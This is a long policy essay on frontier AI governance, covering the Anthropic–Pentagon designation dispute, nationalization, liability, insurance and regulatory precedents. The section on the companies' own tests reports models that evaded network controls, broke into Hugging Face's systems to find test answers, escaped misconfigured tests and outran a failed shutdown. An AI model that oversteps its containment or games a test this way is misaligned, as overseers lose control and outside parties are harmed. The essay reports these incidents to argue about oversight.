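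Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The whole official justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, who claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. In court, the government did not dispute evidence that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Michael had also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" comments to the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

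Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes their reasoning. Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product even with noble intentions, and that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but it shaped every new version, and the department could not keep using old ones forever. Officials also cited a report that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and according to Lin, Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

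The two courts were partly considering different risks. Lin's findings show that Anthropic could not switch Claude off during a battle. Katsas was concerned that the next model might "fail to engage" (a phrase quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*) when a defense system needed it. The department tests each new version before installing it, but tests can miss a refusal that appears only in rare conditions.

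That worry is reasonable, but it applies to any AI supplier. According to Lin, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' models. Anthropic differed mainly in saying openly what it would not allow, and penalizing that openness gives suppliers a reason not to disclose their reservations.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the California injunction and the Washington designation were both in force, and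 appeals could take years.

### Whether a supplier may set the terms

The department's argument starts from democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces and answers for what they do, but nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department. If one company can forbid a lawful use because it disapproves, another could forbid a use the country needs for its defense.

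Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their limits, but only if the department called the company for permission each time, an arrangement no army would want to depend on. In an interview quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he added that most of the department's suppliers develop weapons, so a tool they are not allowed to use for that purpose is of little value to them.

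These are good reasons not to buy Claude, but a company does not gain command of the army by declining to sell something for a particular purpose. Anthropic accepted that the department could choose not to buy Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals judges the government can simply not buy a model that does not meet its needs.

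The case for punishing Anthropic is much weaker. The company estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of the contract. Every other supplier can see from a penalty of that size what a disagreement may cost. Henderson, a Republican appointee, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

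Lin also thought the government had contradicted itself by threatening to treat Claude as essential under the Defense Production Act days before it called the company a danger. That is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a buyer has most to fear from an unreliable supplier when it cannot do without the product. But this fear explains only why the department would remove Claude from military systems, not why an airline that also flies troops should have to stop using Claude to answer its customers' questions.

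The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives the executive branch wide discretion, because its own lawyers decide first, often in secret, what is lawful. Congress has a better claim to settle the matter than either Hegseth or Amodei, and could do so by writing rules for autonomous weapons and AI surveillance.

The dispute divided people who want small government. The libertarian Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of Anthropic, and Ball signed another brief on the same side. A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, supported the department.

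The results are mixed for premise 4, the claim that courts are a better safeguard than new powers for officials. Lin suspended the broad bans 17 days after Anthropic sued, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that judges should not manage how the department obtains vital AI technology during an active war. Courts thus protected Anthropic's right to criticize the government better than its right to set the terms of a military sale. The June export order ended before any judge reviewed it.

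### The case against nationalization

Under the Defense Production Act, officials could have controlled how the military used Claude while private investors still owned Anthropic. Nationalization goes further by giving the state full or partial ownership.

In March 2026 Tyler Cowen argued that the United States would lose its lead in AI if the government took over the AI companies. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarizes his reasoning. Cowen accepts that the government built the atomic bomb through central direction, but he says private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more powerful. He adds that leading researchers earn tens of millions of dollars and that governments have a poor record with large, advanced software projects. In his view, government purchasing rules would slow the companies down, and competitors would overtake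 them. He prefers fast private development, with the military as a careful customer.

Cowen's evidence shows where the talent is today, but a public project would not necessarily have to pay civil-service salaries or follow ordinary purchasing rules, since Congress could exempt it from both. However, Congress has rarely given an agency that much freedom for long, and a project that spent public money on eight-figure salaries would be easy to attack at the next election. Cowen's argument also assumes the country needs to move as fast as possible. Someone who wants slower progress might welcome some of the slowdown, provided that China slowed down as well.

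Ball fears the loss of foreign researchers, which would make a public project even harder to staff. He also doubts that the public would consent to the expense. Many Americans already dislike privately funded data centers, and a public project would need hundreds of billions of dollars in taxes, perhaps trillions, to build its own. A $500 billion project would cost about $3,800 per American household. Ball also objects that a Pentagon-run project would lack the dynamism needed to spread AI through the economy.

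Buying the existing companies would be expensive too. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so buying half of that company alone would cost nearly $1 trillion at the market price. The proposal to nationalize the leading developers if they fail financially would avoid most of this expense, but a company that investors value so highly looks unlikely to fail.

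A partial stake, such as the half that Senator Sanders wants, could leave managers and salaries alone, so much of Cowen's argument would not apply to it. But it would create a conflict of interest. If the government owned half of a $2 trillion company, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by 10 percent would cost the Treasury $100 billion. Officials would have a reason to go easy on the company and to hinder its competitors. The revenue-sharing deals for chip exports created the same conflict on a smaller scale.

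The most serious objection is that a state with a monopoly on advanced AI could use it to rule without consent. Governments have always needed many people to control a population, and those people can refuse. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989 to watch 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that ratio, the United States would need almost two million, and many would object, leak or do the job badly. A capable AI system could monitor every message and camera feed without these employees. Amodei had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a January 2026 essay, which appears in the court record, and the surveillance limit in Anthropic's contract was meant to address a small part of this danger.

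The American monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949 did not lead to tyranny at home. But unlike AI, which is well suited to watching a government's own citizens, an atomic bomb is almost useless for watching or arresting them.

### The case for a public project

Foreign intelligence services badly want to steal frontier models, and the companies that have them hire quickly and connect their systems to millions of customers. A government could vet everyone involved, keep the most dangerous models on isolated networks and put armed guards around the buildings.

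Past government projects only partly support this hope. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used a hacking tool that the National Security Agency had developed and failed to protect. The government could also improve security without owning AI companies, by helping them protect their models or requiring them to do so. Anthropic already holds a top-secret clearance.

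A public project could also end the race between American companies. It could pause to run more tests without losing customers to a rival, and it would not need the antitrust waiver that Amodei asked for in September. With fewer developers, a reckless release would be less likely, unless the project set off a military race with China. But outsiders would have no second American developer to compare it with, and if its safety methods had a serious flaw, there might be nobody else using different ones.

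The remaining argument is that decisions affecting everyone should be made by people whom voters can remove. A public project could publish its aims, answer to Congress and share the profits. Whether it would do so depends on how much of it is secret. Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president. A project built to keep its models from spies would have similar reasons to keep them from legislators, which would make democratic control harder.

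### Which kind of power to fear

The fear of tyranny applies to companies as well. If one company or a few held systems far more capable than anyone else's, their executives could influence markets, news and elections, and decide which countries and businesses could use the systems. Anthropic alone chose who received Mythos in April 2026. Its November share sale lets the public buy voting shares, but shareholders generally vote in proportion to what they own, and people who are affected by its products but own no shares have no vote.

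The Constitution also protects people mainly from the state. Anthropic won in California because the First Amendment forbids officials from punishing critics. If Anthropic cut off a customer for criticizing the company, the customer would usually have no First Amendment claim. It could still sue for breach of contract, complain to a competition authority, or buy from another company.

However, a company cannot tax, conscript or imprison anyone, and it operates under a government that can do all of these things to its executives. No one has comparable power over a national government. A private developer can also refuse the state, as Anthropic did, which would have been much harder for a state laboratory. But one company's refusal restrains officials only if the others refuse too. Hegseth told Amodei that he had plenty of other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon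 within hours of the break with Anthropic.

Several of these protections work because the powerful need other people. Soldiers can disobey an illegal order, and engineers can resign. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and the government still needs people like them to build its AI. Very capable AI would weaken this protection against both states and companies, because it could do the work of anyone who refused or resigned. If most of a government's revenue came from machines, it would also depend less on a willing, tax-paying workforce.

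Competition protects people from a company's power as long as its rivals' systems are nearly as good. If AI systems take over the research that improves them, the leading company might get so far ahead that customers would have no comparable alternative. A state monopoly would remove domestic competition from the start.

Elections and courts would still exist with the same formal powers, but both need officials to accept results they dislike. A judge has no soldiers and depends on the executive branch to obey, or on others, such as police officers, civil servants and members of Congress, to insist that it does. A government that could govern without their cooperation would find it easier to ignore a ruling. A company that ignored one would still face the police, until its systems became strong enough to resist them.

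The power argument therefore gives little support to a monopoly of either kind. More of these protections remain in place when there are several private developers and a government that can restrain them but does not own them. However, each additional developer adds to the risk of accidents and misuse. People who most fear a catastrophe caused by a careless company or a terrorist may find that added risk too high, while those who most fear a government that no longer needs its citizens' consent will be more willing to accept it.

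## What markets get wrong, and how the two kinds of failure compare

Several private developers may threaten liberty less than one state laboratory would, but each decides for itself how much to spend on preventing a disaster. The best case for state oversight is that developers will spend too little, even if their leaders are honest and well informed. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on strangers, and a company that slows down to prevent one may lose customers to a rival.

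An external cost is harm that falls on people outside a transaction. When a developer sells access to a model, both the developer and the customer expect to gain. If the customer then uses the model to attack a hospital, the patients suffer a loss that had no effect on the price.

### A company that cannot pay

The usual legal remedy for an external cost is to make whoever caused the harm pay for it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why this stops working when the harm is very large. A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that does $100,000 of damage than one that does $30,000, because he loses everything either way. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant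 that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

Ball's earlier example in Hyperdimensional of an $800 billion company and a $5 trillion cyberattack shows the size of the gap. Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage point. On average, it would save the public 0.001 × $5 trillion, or $5 billion. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so the precaution would save its shareholders at most 0.001 × $800 billion, or $0.8 billion. Shareholders who care only about money would therefore reject the precaution if it cost $1 billion, even though it would save the public $5 billion.

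The gap depends heavily on how much the company is worth.

| Company's worth | Most it gains from the precaution | Share of the $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $0.06 billion | 1.2 percent |
| $800 billion | $0.8 billion | 16 percent |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | 40 percent |
| $5 trillion or more | $5 billion | 100 percent |

The first three rows could all describe Anthropic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) put the company's value at about $60 billion in early 2025, Ball used $800 billion, and by October 2026 the company was planning to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams. A company therefore has more reason to prevent a disaster of a given size as its value grows, though its models may also become able to do more damage.

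Ball infers that companies have little incentive to prevent such catastrophes if prevention is expensive today. His figures support a weaker conclusion, since $0.8 billion would pay for a great deal of safety work. But that sum is right only if the victims would win in court. If the company thinks investigators have only a 50% chance of tracing the attack to its model, the threat of a lawsuit gives it half as much incentive to act.

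### Why a company may release too soon

Competition also distorts the timing of releases. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of disaster by the same 0.1 percentage point but cost the company $3 billion in sales. If most of those customers bought a similar model from a rival, the public might lose only $0.5 billion from the delay, which is worth it to avoid $5 billion of expected harm. But the company would lose $3 billion to protect $0.8 billion, so it releases the model.

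MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe how this pressure affects people who take the danger seriously. Each developer believes that somebody will build very dangerous systems anyway, and that it would be better if a responsible company did it first. Sam Altman made this argument in an email to Elon Musk in 2015, before they founded OpenAI to compete with Google. A decade later, some researchers at Anthropic reasoned the same way about their own rivals. Concern about safety can therefore speed up the race, even though everyone in it would prefer to slow down.

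However, companies also ignore benefits they cannot charge for. A hospital that uses a model to repair its software may gain far more than it pays. The cost of delaying AI can be roughly estimated, although an essay from the Cato Institute calls the cost of strangling it "incalculable." American output is around $30 trillion a year. If AI eventually raised that by 1 percent, the low end of the forecasts the essay mentions, a month's delay to the whole technology would cost about $25 billion, or five times what the precaution above is worth. Holding back one company's next model for a month would cost much less, because its customers would still have the current one. External costs are therefore a good reason to delay a few unusually dangerous models, but not to slow down AI in general.

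### What happened in the companies' own tests

Supporters of oversight got their best evidence in 2026 from what happened inside the companies before they released anything. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with weaker safeguards than in the versions customers use. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for answers to the test. OpenAI did not intend to release the model most responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot."

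According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team inside the company noticed about a month before the breach that models were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for breaking through obstacles in this way.

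Other developers had similar trouble. Meta reported that its models had attacked real systems during tests, and Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models got out of badly configured tests and into outside systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. By late September, as Mills reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases of troubling behavior. Most of these cases caused no known real-world harm, some came from tests that developers had designed to provoke misbehavior, and a company may run hundreds of thousands of tests, so the total is less alarming than it sounds.

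OpenAI's controls were still failing two months after the attack. On September 20 a model in training got past a network filter. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and training ran for another two and a half hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. OpenAI also took 84 days to tell an Australian agency that its models had broken into the agency's website.

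Ordinary market discipline does little at this stage. Customers can stop buying an unreliable product, but no customer had seen the model that led the attack, and Hugging Face had never agreed to the risks of the test. Fear of embarrassment and lawsuits was not enough to make the company stop after the June alarm.

Yet private companies also did much of what a regulator would have wanted. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI published a 37-page account on the same day that METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. A skeptic of markets can answer that the reports and the pause came only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

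The federal government was poorly prepared to do better. Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026) reports that in January 2025 the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats. The administration also eliminated a third of the staff at the agency that protects critical infrastructure from attack.

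A rule requiring approval before release would also have missed the July attack, because the main model was never up for release. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want the law to cover how companies develop and test their models. Such a law would address the actual problem, but it would require officials to judge experiments whose results even the designers failed to foresee.

### Which private remedies still work

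Small-government writers answer the case for oversight with four private remedies: liability, insurance, reputation and customers' demand for reliability. The Cato essay claims that existing law can handle "much of the possible downside." That is plausible for fraud and faulty products but harder to defend for catastrophes.

Liability works better than Ball's example suggests if courts use the right rule. Under negligence, unlike strict liability, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the chance of the $5 trillion disaster is 1 percent, and a $4 billion precaution would cut it to 0.9 percent. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the company's expected payment from $8 billion to $7.2 billion, so the company would not spend $4 billion on it. Under negligence, the precaution frees the company from liability, so its expected payment falls from $8 billion to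 nothing, and it takes the precaution. Shavell proved more generally that negligence can produce proper care even when the harm exceeds what the company owns.

The negligence rule has two weaknesses here. It works only if courts can determine which precautions were reasonable in a field where experts disagree, and if companies expect them to get the answer right. The rule also does nothing about the danger that remains after a company has taken care. In the example, that danger is a 0.9 percent chance of losing $5 trillion, an expected harm of $45 billion that the company can ignore when it decides whether to build the model.

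*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, makes the most ambitious case for liability. Because some harms would be too large for any company to pay for, Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. When a smaller accident reveals the same danger as a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. If one $5 trillion catastrophe occurred for every hundred near misses, the charge for each near miss would be $50 billion, which a large developer could pay and would badly want to avoid. For comparison, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

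Courts would have to change the law considerably to do this. As *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes, punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that did not happen. The scheme also fails if a disaster comes without near misses. Weil acknowledges in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that liability cannot make a leading developer pay for drawing its rivals into a reckless race.

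Insurance reaches its limits much sooner. A company that bought full cover for Ball's disaster would spend 84 cents of each premium dollar on losses its shareholders would never bear, so few would buy it voluntarily. The state could make insurance compulsory, but Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, which is 0.4 percent of $5 trillion. Even the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, would fall far short. Insurers are already wary of smaller AI risks. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, and EconoFact says Anthropic reportedly drew on its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

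Compulsory insurance can also make a company less careful. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell found that it helps when insurers can see how careful a customer is and weakens care when they cannot. An insurer can easily check whether a developer has installed a monitoring tool, but would find it much harder to know how on-call staff will respond to an alarm at a bad moment. The staff's response was the weak point at OpenAI in June.

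The largest technology companies could easily pay $20 billion, so for harms of that size Trout worries less about their ability to pay than about racing, overconfidence and their shared reputation. He recommends compulsory catastrophe insurance through a specialized insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not pay for the research. His conclusion about ability to pay does not extend to a $5 trillion harm, and his remedy needs a law. It also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance will probably not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless courts first hold them liable.

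Reputation is a weaker safeguard than it looks, for the reason Trout gives. If a disaster at one company turned the public against the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did to nuclear power, that company would bear only part of the damage, so it would have too little reason to prevent it. Customers' demand for reliability protects customers but does little to protect anyone else. A bank will avoid a model that makes mistakes with its accounts, but it has little reason to avoid a reliable model that also helps somebody attack a power grid on another continent.

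### Comparing real institutions

In 1969, Harold Demsetz argued that real institutions should be compared with each other, never with an ideal. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes three fallacies he thought people commit when they ignore this rule. They assume that some other arrangement must be better, that improvements cost nothing, or that people could be different.

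Supporters of oversight make one mistake when they assume, from OpenAI's failures, that a regulator would have prevented them. The regulator available in 2026 belonged to a government that had cut its own cyber investigators and used a nationality rule to respond to a jailbreak. Supporters make another mistake when they expect the regulator's officials to be braver and better informed than the staff on call.

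The same rule applies equally to skeptics of government intervention. Weil's system of near-miss damages does not exist, nor do insurers with $5 trillion, so nobody can offer either as an existing alternative to a licensing agency. Demsetz himself did not always follow the rule. Cole (2013) notes in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Demsetz's famous article on property rights, published two years before he stated the rule, claimed to compare institutions but examined only private property. Skeptics of government make a similar mistake when they list the failures of agencies without examining how courts have handled the same danger.

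Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) offers a practical way to make the comparison. It identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation will work better. For frontier AI, some of these factors favor liability and others favor regulation.

- **Knowledge.** Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favors liability. The advantage is smaller than usual because the models keep surprising their makers.
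- **Ability to pay.** A catastrophe would exceed what any developer could pay, which favors regulation.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, which also favors regulation.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts spend money mainly when harm occurs, while a regulator has to review harmless models too. This favors liability.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that either liability or regulation can work better. Regulators set the wrong standards because they know too little, and liability is too weak because some companies escape a lawsuit or cannot pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone, since their errors have different causes and each covers part of what the other misses. This finding is somewhat at odds with the case for small government,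 but it does not support a powerful licensing agency either, because the less officials know, the lighter their rules should be.

### Aviation

Theory is of limited help in judging which failure is worse, and the records of actual regulators vary widely. Air travel is the usual success story. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that a passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. In the United States, the risk fell while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve every new type of airliner.

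The FAA doesn't deserve all the credit. Airlines, manufacturers and their insurers lose heavily from a crash, and the people at greatest risk are paying customers. Crashes are also public and easy to count, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates them without having to defend its own earlier approvals. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's similar proposal for AI, in which companies would log every case of serious misbehavior and investigate the worst ones in depth.

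Certifying a new aircraft takes years, and the system still fails. The FAA left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Private lawsuits have also been costly for aviation. American small-plane production fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to under 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits over aircraft that were sometimes decades old, though recessions and fuel prices also hurt them. Congress then barred most suits over small planes more than 18 years old.

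The airline industry also provides one of the best examples of government failure. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out, and Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* lists this among the cases Demsetz used to argue that monopoly usually comes from government. Flying kept getting safer after Congress deregulated routes and fares in 1978. The federal government had regulated safety well through one agency while another regulated competition badly.

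Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, cited the FAA as a model for AI. They proposed requiring developers of the riskiest systems to convince a regulator that the systems are safe enough, and suggested that a licensing system might cover development as well as release. Engineers know fairly well what makes a wing fail, but the main difficulty with AI, which Anderljung and Korinek conceded, is that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

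### Nuclear power

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely because the worst accidents in both would mainly hurt outsiders and could bankrupt the operator. American nuclear regulation has an excellent safety record by the usual measure, since no member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by a US commercial reactor, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

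The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and opened about seven years late. Regulation was only one cause of the overruns and delays, along with bad management and a shortage of experienced builders. South Korea, which also licenses its reactors, built a few standard designs repeatedly at a fraction of the American cost. American utilities that gave up on nuclear power often burned coal instead. Coal smoke kills people every year, but nobody blames a nuclear regulator for those deaths.

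The United States dealt with the judgment-proof problem in nuclear power through a bargain. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that private companies were long reluctant to invest in the industry. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators liable without proof of fault and combined private and public insurance, with federal backing for both. It also capped total liability at the most insurance the industry could obtain, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

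Trout recommended a similar bargain for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. If the law caps liability well above what the company owns and requires insurance up to the cap, the company has more at stake than before, and so more reason to be careful. But the public still bears any losses above the cap. American nuclear operators and their insurers could now raise roughly $16 billion after an accident, while the Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion.

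Some of the improvement after Three Mile Island came from the utilities, which realized that one careless operator could ruin them all and founded their own inspectorate within months. This is the best example of a shared reputation producing better safety, although it took a meltdown, and the utilities did not have to fear losing customers to one another.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Union passed the most ambitious AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's heaviest duties, which cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, the National Law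 Review reported.

European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and businesses and several governments had pressed for relief. This is close to what Hayek's argument predicts. Legislators imposed duties before anybody could say in detail how to meet them, and companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to. But the Union corrected the mistake before the duties took effect. Nobody can yet say whether the law has made AI safer. It may also have missed the most serious incident so far. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the law's reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

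Britain chose a much lighter approach. Its AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The institute tests frontier models with the developers' consent and cannot block their release. For a tiny fraction of the cost of a reactor, Britain got a staff of respected experts and early access to leading American models, including Fable 5. It probably helped that the pay was good, that political backing was strong, and that companies had little to fear from cooperating with an institute that could not punish them.

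The institute's record is modest if judged by the disasters it has prevented, though nobody can count those. Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards despite the institute's testing, and the June order showed that the institute's access depends on Washington's goodwill.

### Can government action be inherently bad?

Governments are not inherently bad at handling dangerous technology, if "inherently" means that any government will handle any such technology badly. These records vary too much for that, sometimes within one government and one industry. A skeptic can still argue that governments usually do badly under certain conditions, and these records suggest which ones. Officials did best where failures were visible and frequent enough to learn from, someone independent investigated them, and companies had their own reasons to want safety. They did worst where they set prices, decided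 who could compete, or wrote detailed requirements before anyone knew how to meet them.

Frontier AI only partly meets the favorable conditions. Small failures are now plentiful, but the companies hold most of the evidence, and outsiders can investigate only when invited. Catastrophes are too rare to learn from and would mostly hurt people who are not customers. A licensing agency for AI would therefore be more like the nuclear regulator than the FAA, with a real chance of keeping AI safe but enormous drawbacks. Requiring companies to record and report incidents would give officials a kind of work they have done well.

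Whether the tradeoff is worth making depends partly on which mistakes people can undo. Winter and Bullock describe a choice between acting too early, which can lock in bad rules, and acting too late, when the chance to act may have passed. Delaying a model's approval can also do permanent harm, even though a government can always approve the model next month. Patients can die while waiting for a treatment, and an industry can lose its skills, as American reactor builders did during decades with few orders.

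Mistakes from allowing too much vary even more in how easily they can be reversed. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can recall model weights once they are published or reverse an epidemic through the courts.

Even an irreversible danger is not enough by itself to justify waiting, because the delay also has to teach somebody something. Let *d* be the chance that another month of testing would reveal a real danger in time to prevent it, *p* the chance that the danger exists and would lead to disaster, *H* the harm and *b* the benefit the public loses by waiting. The month is worthwhile if

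*d·p·H* > *b*

With a 0.1 percent chance of a $5 trillion harm, the expected harm, *p·H*, is $5 billion. If waiting for a test costs the public $3 billion, it is worthwhile only if the test has better than a 60 percent chance of finding the danger. A test that catches half of such dangers would lose $0.5 billion on average. The case for making a developer wait is therefore strongest just before it publishes the weights of a very capable model, and it holds only if the testers are good at finding dangers.

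## How conservatives and libertarians disagree with one another

Some Americans who distrust government want Congress to leave AI alone, while others want Congress to stop companies from releasing models that officials have not tested. Each camp rejects a different part of the small-government case.

| Policy | Who favors it | Where it breaks with the others |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI rules | Adam Thierer, Reason magazine, much of the Cato Institute | Denies that more state control is inevitable |
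| One light federal law that displaces state laws | The White House, Juan Londono of Cato | Thinks the main intervention to stop comes from the states |
| A narrow state role in catastrophic risks | Dean Ball, Tyler Cowen | Doubts that companies and courts can handle catastrophes |
| Strong limits on AI companies | Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Steve Bannon | Distrusts the companies at least as much as the officials |
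| Strict controls on China | Brian Mast, Jim Banks | Thinks export controls are worth their errors |

### The reasons for each position

Thierer's June 2026 paper for the R Street Institute criticizes progressives, conservative populists, security hawks and AI companies for proposing government control. Some of his best evidence concerns how officials use powers they already have. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. Officials with similar power over AI companies could press them to change their models' answers, even if the officials got that power for a good safety reason.

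Opponents of new rules also say that the law already covers most harm. In *Freedom First*, Friedman (2026) points out that fraud law applies to AI-generated deception and that civil rights law forbids discrimination whether a person or a machine is responsible. He wants anyone who proposes a restriction to prove that it is necessary and narrow. His examples all involve a wrongdoer whom a victim can find and sue, so they leave Ball's point about terrorists and pandemics unanswered.

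Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) proposes restraining the state through technology, as privacy activists did with encryption. Developers would train models to respect liberty, so officials could not easily use them for mass surveillance. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon shows a weakness in this plan, because officials can exclude a company whose models refuse such work and buy from one whose models comply.

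The White House and some Cato scholars would accept a federal law if it replaced state ones. In its four-page framework of March 2026, the administration prefers existing agencies to a new AI regulator, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law has to displace state laws to do any good, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. After the November elections, Londono advised Congress in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) to pass a narrow law with a clear threshold for catastrophic risk, curbs on executive power, and a requirement that a judge approve any shutdown beforehand.

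Ball opposes almost all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination and taxes meant to protect jobs. He makes an exception for regulation that addresses catastrophes people cause by misusing advanced models. Cowen also accepts some permanent state involvement, mainly because he expects a worse outcome without it.

Populists fear for jobs and children, and they see AI companies as another concentration of unaccountable power. In September 2025 Hawley and a Democratic colleague, Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill to bar developers from releasing advanced models that had not gone through a federal testing program. Religious conservatives also worry about human dignity. Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump in May 2025 to warn against autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. In his interview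 with 80,000 Hours, Ball said that people who fear an AI disaster fit in better on the right than on the left. He thinks some progressive critics dislike technology companies too much to believe that the companies are about to build anything important.

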